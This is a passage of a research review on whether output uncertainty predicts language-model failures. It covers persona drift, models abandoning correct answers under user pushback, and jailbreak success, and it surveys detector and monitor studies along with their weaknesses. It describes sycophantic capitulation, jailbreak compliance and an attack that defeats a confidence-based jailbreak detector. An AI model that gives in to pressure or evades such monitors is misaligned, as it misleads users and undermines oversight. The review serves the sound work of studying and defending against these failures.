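- how much the expected number of failed criteria has risen in the last three turns, compared with the last ten;
- how many high-risk replies have come in a row;
- how much the reply quality has recently worsened on any single criterion.

The index uses only the text, so it doesn't measure output uncertainty. It predicted failures within the next three turns with an AUROC of 0.806. Pendyala also compared the five turns before a failure with the five turns before those, which gave 312 usable pairs. The index was 0.072 higher just before the failure, and a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.007). But the index combines three standardised features in a way that gives it a standard deviation of at least 1 in the training data, so the rise is small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

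Failures were so common that the rise in the index may not be an early sign. In the main dataset, 46 percent of replies counted as failures. If failures occurred independently, 95 percent of five-turn stretches would contain at least one. The turns before a failure therefore usually include earlier failures, and the index may rise because bad replies come in clusters. An operator watching for persona drift needs a warning before the first serious departure, and this analysis does not isolate that first departure.

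The results were also weaker on new data. Pendyala divided turns into low, medium and high risk. In the main dataset, failure followed within three turns for 89 percent of high-risk turns and 38 percent of low-risk ones, a ratio of 2.3. Over five turns, the ratio was 1.65 in the main dataset, but 1.25 and 1.55 in two held-out datasets. In a third held-out dataset, the groups' failure rates did not differ significantly one turn ahead, and the ratio was 1.19 ten turns ahead.

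Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the failures. Human reviewers accepted about 96 percent of the labels in random samples, so labelling errors are probably not the main concern. But all the conversations came from one public collection and two old generations of GPT models, so a modern assistant that fails in 2 percent of its replies might not show the same clusters.

### Predicting the first wrong answer

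Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly, then sent up to eight scripted objections, such as "Are you sure?" and "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." They recorded the first turn on which the answer became wrong. The data cover nine models and 36,951 turns. In these failures, the model gave in to objections, but the forecasting method could apply to other breakdowns.

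The method is survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Its central quantity is the hazard, the probability of failing at a turn among conversations that have lasted until then:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t),

where T is the turn of the first failure. If 10 of 100 conversations fail at turn 1, the hazard is 10 percent. If 18 of the remaining 90 fail at turn 2, it is 20 percent. The share that survives both turns is the product of the chances of surviving each, 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent.

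Some conversations reach eight objections without a failure. Survival analysis treats these as censored, meaning that any first failure would come after observation stops. Leaving them out would make models look too fragile, and assuming they never fail would make models look too stable. This approach would also suit research on persona drift, because most real conversations end without a breakdown.

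To predict failure, Li, Krishnan and Padman measured how much the meaning of the user's messages changed, using the distance between the embeddings of consecutive messages. They found that a large change from one message to the next raised the hazard of failure, while a large total distance over the conversation lowered it. For GPT-4o, each additional unit of distance between consecutive messages multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. A unit is the distance between two messages whose embeddings have zero similarity.

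This may have explanations other than models tolerating gradual change and struggling with sudden change. The objections followed fixed templates, so a large distance may indicate that the user has switched to a more persuasive kind of objection. Total distance can also only increase, so conversations that survive longer have more turns to accumulate it. The study's own results conflict on whether a large total distance is protective. Conversations in the top quarter for total distance lasted a median of 4.2 turns, while low-risk ones lasted at least 7.8.

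The forecast gave useful warning of failures. At each turn, the researchers estimated the probability of a failure within the next two turns and raised an alarm if it exceeded a threshold chosen on the training data. Of 140 test conversations, 88 failed. The alarm sounded before the failure in 76 percent of these, with a median lead time of two turns, but it also sounded in 19 percent of the conversations that did not fail. A simpler alarm that used only changes in the messages caught 62 percent of failures and sounded in 32 percent of the conversations that did not fail.

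The better monitor also used information about which model was answering and the question's subject and difficulty. An operator would know these facts at the start, and they could account for much of the improvement. Li, Krishnan and Padman did not measure entropy, but they suggest that future work add estimates of the model's confidence.

### Entropy during long tasks

The most direct test of uncertainty before a failure used agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as web search. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave hard research questions to five open models with between 27 billion and 1 trillion parameters. At each step, they recorded the model's stated confidence and several measures based on token probabilities, including entropy. They then tried to predict from only the steps up to a given point whether the final answer would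 be wrong.

Halfway through a run, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90 percent of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Stated confidence then reached 0.85 on the final step, so it detected wrong answers well but gave poor early warning. Even with the complete run, entropy's AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.75, depending on the model and question set. Combining five measures did not improve early prediction.

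Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction during a run. In one run, the agent's stated confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent over four unsuccessful searches. It then found the right person and finished at 95 percent. An alarm at the fourth step would have interrupted a successful run. On one set of questions, 87 percent of runs included at least one change of direction, and stated confidence became more informative only after the last one. The researchers also found that restarting after a low-confidence final answer worked better than intervening during the run.

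Some failures may have no visible early sign. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), three language models read failed dialogues and agent runs and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 5 to 11 percent of turns received high ratings, and the first of these came 59 to 84 percent of the way through on average, depending on the dataset. But the raters saw only the text, so the failing model's probabilities could have changed earlier.

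An agent can also fail while its token-level entropy is low. In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that confidently keeps repeating the same action. Their risk score therefore combines the surprisal of content words with signs of repetition and of mismatches between the agent's actions and their results. It uses the strongest sign at each step and gives extra weight to the worst steps, so that averaging does not hide a short breakdown. In customer-service dialogues involving tools, the score improved the AUROC for predicting failure by up to 37 percent over simpler measures. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports that tracing how uncertainty passes between an agent's steps also predicts failure better than entropy alone, especially when only part of the run is available.

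Whether wrong runs have high or low entropy can depend on the software around the model. *AlphaDiana* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B with several agent harnesses, the programs that supply its tools and manage its steps. With one harness, wrong runs had higher entropy than correct ones, but with another, and when the model answered directly, many wrong runs were long and had low entropy. An operator who changed the harness might therefore have to change whether the alarm responds to high or low entropy, as well as adjust its threshold.

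A conversation's trajectory can help predict failure, at least when failures are common or a user keeps applying pressure. None of these studies shows that entropy adds much to the prediction. The halfway result may not carry over to persona drift. An agent searching for an answer often recovers by trying another route, but nothing may prompt a companion chatbot to stop flattering its user once it has begun. The chatbot's uncertainty could therefore be more informative, or it could stay low throughout.

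## Does uncertainty predict that a model will give in to pushback?

A model that is unsure of its first answer is more likely to drop it when the user objects. An operator could therefore use uncertainty at the start of a conversation to spot answers at risk, but would miss many cases, because models also abandon answers they had seemed certain of. To serve as an early warning, uncertainty would have to change in the turns before the model gives in, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does. The evidence is also about giving in to pushback rather than persona drift.

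### How MUSE separates doubt from sycophancy

A model might give in because its training rewarded agreement with users, or because it had no firm answer to begin with. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, try to separate these causes with a framework called MUSE, which measures uncertainty before the user objects. For each question, the software takes these steps:

1. It asks the model a multiple-choice question with ten options 100 times, at a temperature of 1, and counts how often the model picks each option.
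2. It computes the decision-space entropy of the counts, which is 0 bits if the model always picks the same option.
3. It asks the question again with only four options, the correct one and three wrong ones drawn at random, and records the model's choice.
4. It draws another wrong option at random, presents it as an alternative, and asks the model to decide between this option and its original choice.

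If the model picks the new option, this counts as a switch. In the basic version, the model is only asked to consider the alternative, so the pressure is mild.

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters on questions about medical diagnosis (921), medical treatment (631), economics (844) and business (789). To limit costs, they gave GPT-5.4 only 300 questions from each set, with 50 samples per question. The table gives the average switch rates for the seven models, where "certain" means an entropy of 0 bits.

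| Task | Switch rate when certain | Switch rate when uncertain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 10.6 points |
| Treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 10.6 points |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 27.5 points |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.7 points |

On every task, models were therefore more likely to switch when uncertain, but they still switched in 10 to 29 percent of cases when certain. These figures are averages, and individual models differed widely. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7 percent of economics questions when certain and 77 percent when uncertain. For Granite 4.1 30B on diagnosis, the rates were 25.2 and 25.4 percent, so uncertainty had almost no predictive value. Olmo 3.1 32B switched slightly less often on business questions when it was uncertain.

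Models also generally switched answers more often when the suggestion supposedly came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. On economics questions, this attribution raised the switch rates of Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B even at zero entropy. For GPT-5.4, it changed only how steeply the switch rate rose with entropy. An entropy threshold that works for one user might therefore fail for another who claims to be an expert.

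### Was the model really certain?

Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy", but some of these switches may have another cause. About 37 percent of the time, even 100 samples will miss an option that has a 1 percent chance of being picked, so entropy estimated from samples can be zero when the model is still slightly uncertain.

A larger problem is that the entropy comes from the question with ten options, whereas the model defends an answer to the version with four. Suppose a model always picks the same wrong option out of ten. In two cases out of three, the random draw leaves this option out of the four, so the model has to choose another, in which it may have little confidence. In one case out of nine, the alternative in the last step is the model's original favourite, so switching returns the model to its own view. MUSE still classes the model as certain in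 all these cases. This would matter most on tasks where models are often consistently wrong, and may partly explain why switching at zero entropy was most common on the medical questions.

The same problem affects a follow-up test in which the alternative was always the wrong option that the model had picked most often. Switch rates rose at every level of entropy, including zero. But if a model's usual answer was wrong, the test left that answer out of the first round and then offered it as the alternative.

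### What kind of alarm would this make?

MUSE does not report how well an alarm would perform, but its published switch rates are enough to work this out. Suppose the alarm sounds whenever the samples disagree at all. Let s₀ be the switch rate when the model is certain, s₁ the rate when it is uncertain, s the overall rate, and u the share of questions on which it is uncertain. Then

s = (1 − u)s₀ + u·s₁, so u = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀).

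For GPT-5.4 on business questions, the overall switch rate is 20.4 percent, with 13.9 percent when certain and 29.9 percent when uncertain. This gives

- questions flagged: u = (20.4 − 13.9) / (29.9 − 13.9) = 6.5 / 16.0 = 41 percent;
- switches caught: u·s₁ / s = 0.41 × 29.9 / 20.4 = 60 percent;
- alarms followed by a switch: s₁ = 30 percent.

In 1,000 such questions, the alarm would sound about 406 times. About 121 of these alarms would precede a switch and 285 would be false. The alarm would miss another 83 switches.

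The table compares this with two other cases. The last column shows how often the alarm sounds on questions where the model doesn't switch its answer.

| Model and task | Questions flagged | Switches caught | Alarms that are right | Non-switches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, business | 41% | 60% | 30% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 27B, diagnosis | 8% | 11% | 53% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 4% | 32% | 77% | 1% |

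These results come from rounded figures, so they could be off by about a percentage point. The text of *It's Not Always Sycophancy* also says GPT-5.4 was uncertain on nearly 50 percent of business questions, while the switch rates imply 41 percent.

The alarm is least useful for Gemma, which switched on 41 percent of the diagnosis questions but rarely varied its answers beforehand. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the alarm already sounds at the slightest disagreement between answers. With the same number of samples, no alarm for high entropy could therefore catch more than 11 percent of Gemma's switches. For Llama, the alarm is rare and usually correct, but it misses two-thirds of the switches. For GPT-5.4, it catches more than half, but an alarm raises the probability of a switch only from 20 to 30 percent.

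### Cheaper readings of the first answer

An operator with access to token probabilities can get a similar signal without taking 100 samples. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Lee read the probability of the model's chosen letter, then objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Among answers that were initially right, this probability predicted which ones the model would drop (AUROC 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the model and how long its reply could be).

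High confidence again gave only partial protection. Of the correct answers given with at least 90 percent confidence when the models could reply at length, Qwen3-4B dropped 11.3 percent after the objection and OLMo-2 7B dropped 12.8 percent.

Hidden states may help predict whether a model will give in, beyond what confidence alone predicts. In three of four runs, Lee improved the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 by combining confidence with a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. But *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that such a classifier failed on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.81 on the data used to build it and 0.58 under cross-validation.

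A small pilot, *Yes-Man*, suggests that semantic entropy can miss sycophancy when a model consistently agrees. Two Gemma 3 models answered 30 prompts that combined a false claim with pressure to accept it, with five samples per prompt. A system prompt telling them to be agreeable usually made them endorse the claim, and one telling them to seek the truth made them correct it, but their semantic entropy stayed near zero in both cases. An alarm at 0.1 bits caught none of the smaller model's sycophantic answers and 20 percent of the larger model's. The pilot is too small to establish how often this happens, and it measured uncertainty only after the pressure was applied.

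### Confidence after persuasion

A model may become confident in its new answer after a user talks it out of the original one. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model questions from three factual question sets, then replied with persuasive messages. In their main analysis, they measured confidence by length-normalised likelihood.

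The calibration error at each turn is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the error rose from 6 points on the first turn to 26 on the second, because confidence now far exceeded accuracy. Agreement between several samples was also poorly calibrated. Its error rose from 20 to 28 points on TriviaQA, though it fell slightly on a set of science questions.

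Among conversations in which Llama's confidence rose after the persuasive message, an average of 23.7 percent across the three question sets went from a right answer to a wrong one. A monitor that flags only drops in confidence would therefore miss many cases in which the model gives in. The second confidence reading also came from the reply that contained the new answer, so even a perfect signal there would only detect the change, not predict it.

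Zhang and colleagues reduced the calibration error with a small neural network called MTCal, which averages the hidden states from the language model's last layer and converts the average into a confidence score. They grouped replies from the same turn by their original confidence, then trained MTCal to output each group's accuracy, leaving the language model unchanged. On TriviaQA, MTCal cut Llama's second-turn calibration error from 26 to 2 points. A version trained on all turns together left an error of 21 points, which suggests that a calibrator needs to learn how the relationship between confidence and accuracy changes from turn to turn.

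MTCal requires access to hidden states, so outside developers cannot use it with closed models. It also needs training conversations with each answer marked right or wrong, and Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the marking. A calibrator trained on TriviaQA worked almost as well on the other two question sets, but the researchers did not test larger models or long replies with many claims.

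A score can also have a low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, a calibrator that always outputs 50 percent has no calibration error but cannot identify any mistakes. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, penalises this. For Llama on TriviaQA, MTCal improved the Brier score only from 0.22 to 0.20 over all turns, compared with 0.25 for always outputting 50 percent. MTCal therefore corrects overconfidence much better than it identifies individual errors. It estimates whether the current answer is right, not whether the model will abandon it on the next turn.

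### How long do models hold out?

A monitor has time to give a warning only if the model resists for a while. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models in conversations where users pushed their own answer up to three times. Among the 2,453 conversations in which the model had adopted the user's answer by the end, the change appeared after the first push in 84 percent, after the second in 9 percent and after the third in 7 percent. In most of these failures, the only uncertainty a monitor could have measured beforehand was uncertainty about the first answer.

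*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a five-turn test. It measures roughly how many turns a model holds its position (Turn of Flip) and how often it changes sides (Number of Flips). In debates, the software assigned the model a position and objected in the same words each time. Qwen2.5 7B held its position for an average of 0.83 turns and changed sides 2.63 times, whereas GPT-4o held its position for 4.67 turns. Models did worse when the user's question contained a hidden false belief, and the best of the 17 models on those questions, DeepSeek-R1, held its position for 3.21 turns.

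A persona can also affect how readily a model gives in. When Hong and colleagues told Qwen2.5 7B to reason as a third person named Andrew, it held its debating position longer, for 4.02 turns. However, the same prompt slightly reduced its resistance on questions with false beliefs.

*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) extended the pressure to seven follow-ups. When users kept favouring a wrong answer, Claude Haiku's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell from 77 percent at the first measurement to 44 percent at the second and 30 percent at the last. More than two-thirds of the decline came between the first two measurements. On a harder set of questions, the model changed up to 50 percent of its answers in a turn when its first answer was wrong, compared with about 10 percent when it was right. Liu and colleagues infer that models are less confident when wrong,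 which fits the MUSE results, but they did not measure confidence.

*TRUTH DECAY* reports a form of entropy that measures how varied the wording of the replies is, not how the model distributes probability over possible tokens or answers. This entropy rose over longer conversations, but a model could vary its wording more while becoming more certain, so the result is not evidence that output uncertainty rises before a model gives in.

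Current models can give in much later under persistent pressure. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a sincere but mistaken user who made a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the tested model stated the user's false belief as a general truth. On 100 questions with false assumptions, GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed on 25 by turn 5 and 65 by turn 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 51 and 97. These counts include a few questions on which the model never stated the correct fact. Models resisted longer when the false belief was a stereotype, but the four commercial models still collapsed in 20 to 62 percent of those conversations.

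The difference from *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* probably comes partly from the user's persistence and ability to adapt. DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate by turn 5 was 20 percent with four fixed follow-ups and 50 percent when the simulated user responded to what the model had said. Its final collapse rate was 91 to 93 percent at every temperature setting from 0 to 1, so the collapses were not just due to random sampling.

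The user's wording may also help predict capitulation, although studies disagree about how. In *SPINE*, emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44 percent of turns, compared with 26 percent across all tactics. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* found that emotional appeals worked slightly less well than plain repetition. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), which tested three small models, replacing the standard script with other wordings lowered collapse rates by an average of 13 to 29 points. To be useful, an uncertainty monitor would have to improve on predictions made from the user's messages alone.

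### Does anything change before the model gives in?

Initial uncertainty can show which answers are vulnerable, but because it is measured only once, it cannot show when a model will give in. Suppose two conversations both start at 0.5 bits, and the model gives in at turn 4 of one and turn 20 of the other. Tracking uncertainty over each conversation would be more useful if it rose shortly before the model gave in, for example at turn 3 in the first and turn 18 in the second. To test this, researchers would have to measure uncertainty again after every objection, while the model still held its answer. No known study does this.

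*SPINE* comes closest, but it measures the position stated in the text. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as a judge, scoring each reply from 4 (firmly corrects the user) to 0 (collapse). Tang and colleagues found that a falling score did not reliably predict collapse. They also counted "soft caves", replies that mostly side with the user and no longer contain the correct fact but do not yet endorse the false belief. These counts show how misleading an apparent warning can be. The table gives the results for questions with false assumptions.

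| Model | Soft cave in conversations that collapsed | Soft cave in conversations that held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 of 65 | 21 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18 of 74 | 21 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 of 92 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 97 | 3 of 3 |

Soft caves were more common in conversations that never collapsed, but those conversations also had much more time for one to occur. They lasted all 25 turns, whereas Claude's collapses came at about turn 6 on average. So the difference doesn't mean that soft caves protect the model. Even so, 62 to 80 percent of collapses had no soft cave beforehand. A monitor of the text would need a subtler sign to catch these, and the model's probabilities might or might not provide one.

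Some evidence suggests that a model's probabilities can still favour the right answer while it gives in to pushback. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged reasoning models eight times on each question. When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer on multiple-choice questions, its written reasoning still reached the right answer about half the time. With reasoning switched off, this happened in only 13 to 15 percent of cases.

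The researchers then looked at replies with correct reasoning but a wrong final answer. They measured the probability of each answer letter just after the reasoning, where the model could state its answer. The correct letter was the most likely one in 84 percent of these cases, with an average probability of 0.82. A monitor that checked only this point would measure fairly high confidence in the correct answer just before the model gave the user a wrong one. In 86 percent of such cases, a second judge model agreed with the first about what the reasoning concluded, and it rated most of the others unclear.

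Data for a first test of whether uncertainty changes before a model gives in may already exist. Li and colleagues say they released the answer probabilities from every round, so others could check whether the probability of the correct letter starts to fall before the first switch. With reasoning on, however, the main results include only 67 first switches on one question set and 40 on another. Zhang and colleagues continued their training conversations until the model changed its answer, and measured confidence at each turn. They report how well calibrated the confidence was, but not whether it rose or fell before the answer changed.

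### When the model should change its answer

A model that changes its answer is sometimes correcting a mistake, and an alarm that treats every change as a failure would discourage such corrections. MUSE avoids this problem by suggesting only wrong options, so switching to one never corrects an error. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SYCON Bench because the users in that benchmark never give a valid reason to change position, so a model that ignores good evidence would score as well as one that resists empty pressure.

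Even an objection without evidence can help, because it prompts the model to check its work. Lee found that the result depends on how much the model can write before answering again. When Qwen3-4B had only 96 tokens, it corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers and dropped 8 percent of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 percent and dropped 14 percent. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers dropped, accuracy changes by

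Δ = (1 − a)c − ak.

With 1,024 tokens, initial accuracy was 66 percent, so Δ = 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057, a gain of 5.7 points. Pushback raises accuracy when initial accuracy is below c / (c + k), which is 76 percent here, and lowers it when initial accuracy is above that.

Other tests found more harm than benefit. In Jittham (2026), *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, six older models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the user then asserted the opposite of each answer. The models went from right to wrong in 19.4 percent of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1 percent. These figures imply a 13-point drop in accuracy, but Jittham reports a drop of only 6.3 points from a separate baseline run, so the size of the harm is uncertain. The direction of the effect can also depend on how the user words the pushback. One model in *Anatomy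 of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated an opinion, but did the reverse when the user only expressed doubt.

Uncertain models may also accept suggestions without distinguishing good from bad. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical questions that didn't list the correct answer as an option. When a model rightly chose "None of the above", the researchers suggested either the correct answer or an additional wrong one. The models accepted both at nearly the same rate, which reached 50 percent.

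We cannot tell from uncertainty alone whether a model has changed its answer for a good reason or given in to pushback. Suppose a model gives diagnosis A a probability of 0.7 and diagnosis B 0.3, and the user then reports a test result that is four times as likely if B is correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of A fall from 2.33 to 0.58, which lowers its probability to 0.37, so the model should now favour B. The entropy rises from 0.88 to 0.95 bits, so an alarm triggered by rising entropy would go off even though the change was justified.

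If an operator responds to an alarm by making the model less likely to change its answers, it will keep its mistakes as well as its correct answers. Lee demonstrated this by altering Qwen3-4B's activations in a test where the model had to answer immediately. The model then abandoned none of its right answers, down from 6.1 percent, but it corrected only 1.5 percent of its wrong ones, down from 13.8 percent, and its accuracy did not improve. A better response might be to give a fresh copy of the model the question and any new evidence from the user, without the repeated objections, and compare the two answers.

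## Does uncertainty predict that a jailbreak will succeed?

Output uncertainty helps to recognise some jailbreak prompts, but there is little evidence that it predicts which ones will succeed. No known study has tracked it over the turns before a model complies with a harmful request. Most detectors in this area analyse a single prompt, and many of the tests measure only whether they recognise harmful prompts, not whether they predict that the model will answer. Because this evidence comes from jailbreaks, it applies only indirectly to persona drift.

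### Three targets for a detector

Suppose a user spends six turns leading a model toward instructions it should refuse, and the model provides them at turn 6. A detector could have any of three targets:

- **Harmful prompt:** it notices at turn 6 that the user wants something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse.
- **Compliance now:** it notices at turn 6 that the reply the model is about to write, or has begun to write, will comply.
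- **Compliance later:** it notices at turn 4, while the replies are still acceptable, that a later one will comply.

A detector gives early warning only if it forecasts that the model will later comply. Even a perfect detector of harmful prompts could raise most of its alarms on attacks that the model would have refused anyway. To show that a detector recognises compliance, researchers must compare successful attacks with failed ones, and they must limit that comparison to the earlier turns to show that it forecasts compliance.

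### The first tokens of a reply

The opening words of a reply often show whether the model will refuse, so the detectors that need the least compute use the token probabilities there. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, found that the first token had higher entropy after attacks than after benign prompts, when one or two tokens usually held most of the probability.

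The detector uses more than entropy. It takes the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions and converts them to negative logarithms. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, then uses these 250 numbers to label the prompt as an attack or benign. For OpenAI's models, which revealed only the five most likely tokens, the detector used the first 25 positions instead.

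| Model | Attacks detected | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | under 0.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 93.7% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 13% |

The GPT-4 detection rate is based on only 40 attacks, and all these models are now old. The researchers tested only successful attacks and compared them only with benign prompts, so the results cannot show whether the detector responds to the attack itself or to the model being about to comply.

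Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use only the probability of the most likely first token. They expected models to be less confident after a jailbreak prompt. Some were, but others were more confident. The table gives AUROCs for one family of automatically generated attacks, with low confidence counted as the warning sign.

| Model | Confidence alone | With an added instruction |
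|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.05 | 0.94 |

An AUROC of 0.05 means Vicuna 13B was nearly always more confident after a jailbreak prompt than after a benign one. An alarm for low confidence would have missed almost all of these attacks.

Chen and colleagues made the signal more consistent by adding a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", to the start of every prompt. This raised the model's confidence more on benign prompts than on jailbreak prompts. They also adjusted the temperature used in the calculation, which can change which prompt leaves the model more confident. For example, the top three tokens might have probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and almost 0 after one prompt, and 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 after another. The model is more confident after the second prompt, but at a temperature of 2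 the top probabilities become 0.62 and 0.58, so it is more confident after the first.

With both changes, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 across six models and four groups of attacks. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so these figures do not give the detection rate or false-positive rate at any particular threshold. An attacker who knew both the model and the detector could easily defeat the method. On Vicuna 7B, such an attack reduced the AUROC to 0.48, which is about chance.

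Candogan and colleagues' classifier caught 96 percent of attacks from the same family on Vicuna 13B, where the model was more confident under attack rather than less. A trained classifier can learn that unusually high confidence indicates an attack on a particular model, so the first tokens can reveal an attack even when the model's uncertainty does not rise.

### Detectors adapted from semantic uncertainty

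Other researchers adapted methods for finding wrong answers. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, describe a detector called SENTRY. Although its full name includes "semantic entropy", it does not sample several replies and group them by meaning. It generates the first ten tokens of one reply and computes

score = w₁(−ln p₁) + w₂(−ln p₂) + … + w₁₀(−ln p₁₀),

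where pᵢ is the probability of token i and the weights w sum to 1. A token gets a larger weight if deleting it changes the meaning of the sentence more. An unlikely choice of an important word therefore raises the score more than an unlikely choice of "the".

Rubenbauer and colleagues tested each model with 50 benign prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreak prompts. The table shows the average score for the middle half of each group, and how often the model answered instead of refusing.

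| Model | Benign score | Plain harmful score | Jailbreak score | Plain harmful answered | Jailbreaks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |

The two Llama models refused every plain harmful request, and their uncertainty scores were low because they produced their standard refusals with high confidence. Their scores were much higher on the jailbreaks, nearly all of which succeeded. This fits the idea that high uncertainty is a sign of a successful attack.

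The high scores on jailbreaks may instead come from the unusual wording of those prompts. Mistral answered most of the plain harmful requests, yet its scores on them were about as low as on benign prompts, so complying with a harmful request did not in itself make it uncertain. On Vicuna, the jailbreaks scored slightly lower than the benign prompts. However, the software counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer. This method works poorly for Mistral and Vicuna, so both may have refused more often than the table shows.

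SENTRY raises an alarm when the score exceeds the 75th percentile for benign prompts, so about 25 percent of benign prompts should trigger false alarms. With this threshold, it detected all the successful attacks on Llama 3 8B but only 33 percent of those on Vicuna. In the Llama test, 72 percent of alarms were correct, but about a third of the prompts were successful attacks. The share of correct alarms would be much lower in ordinary use, where successful attacks are rarer.

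In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) use a method closer to semantic entropy. They group a model's sampled replies and compute an entropy score that takes safety into account. They then train a probe to estimate the score from its hidden states before the model replies, which takes about a hundredth of the computation of repeated sampling. On Llama 3.2 3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7 percent.

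The test used 9,697 harmful and 7,000 benign prompts, so these figures measure how well the probe recognises harmful prompts, not whether the model would answer them. Accuracy also combines missed attacks with false alarms, which have very different consequences for an operator. A probe trained on entropy scores may still rely on topic or wording, as Kossen and colleagues suspected of their own probes on biomedical questions.

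### Entropy inside the network

The study whose method looks most like an uncertainty trajectory is Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), *What Intermediate Layers Know*. It measures entropy inside the network while the model reads a prompt. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and normally only the result from the last layer becomes a probability distribution. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to get a distribution from earlier layers:

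p = softmax(Wh).

Here h is the hidden state at one token in one layer. W is the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer to score every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. The entropy of p measures how uncertain the model would be about the next token if processing stopped at that layer. A prompt of 30 tokens gives a series of 29 entropy values for each layer.

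Nikolenko and colleagues compared features of each series' level, such as its average, with features of its trend. One trend feature was Kendall's correlation between token position and entropy. Another, monotonicity, was the share of steps on which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which was down for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B but up for Gemma 7B. For example, a Llama series in which entropy falls on 21 of 28 steps has a monotonicity of 0.75.

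The main tests paired three sets of harmful prompts with two sets of benign ones. The table gives average AUROCs. The middle layer is about 69 percent of the way through each network. The last row uses a third benign set, whose prompts resemble harmful requests.

| Measure | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, middle layer | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's correlation, middle layer | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
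| Kendall's correlation, final layer | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.458 |
| Monotonicity, middle layer, benign look-alikes | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

In the middle layer, the trend in entropy was generally more informative than its average level. On one pair of prompt sets, average entropy had AUROCs of 0.67 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen and 0.62 for Gemma, compared with 0.97, 0.94 and 0.74 for monotonicity. The trend was less informative at the final layer, especially in Gemma. An outside developer can see only the final layer's probabilities, and so would have a weaker signal.

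The advantage of trend over level also mostly disappears near the output. In the last layer probed, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.91 for Llama and 0.92 for Qwen over the six main pairings, while monotonicity had 0.87 and 0.93. These results do not support a general rule that operators should watch the trend and ignore the level.

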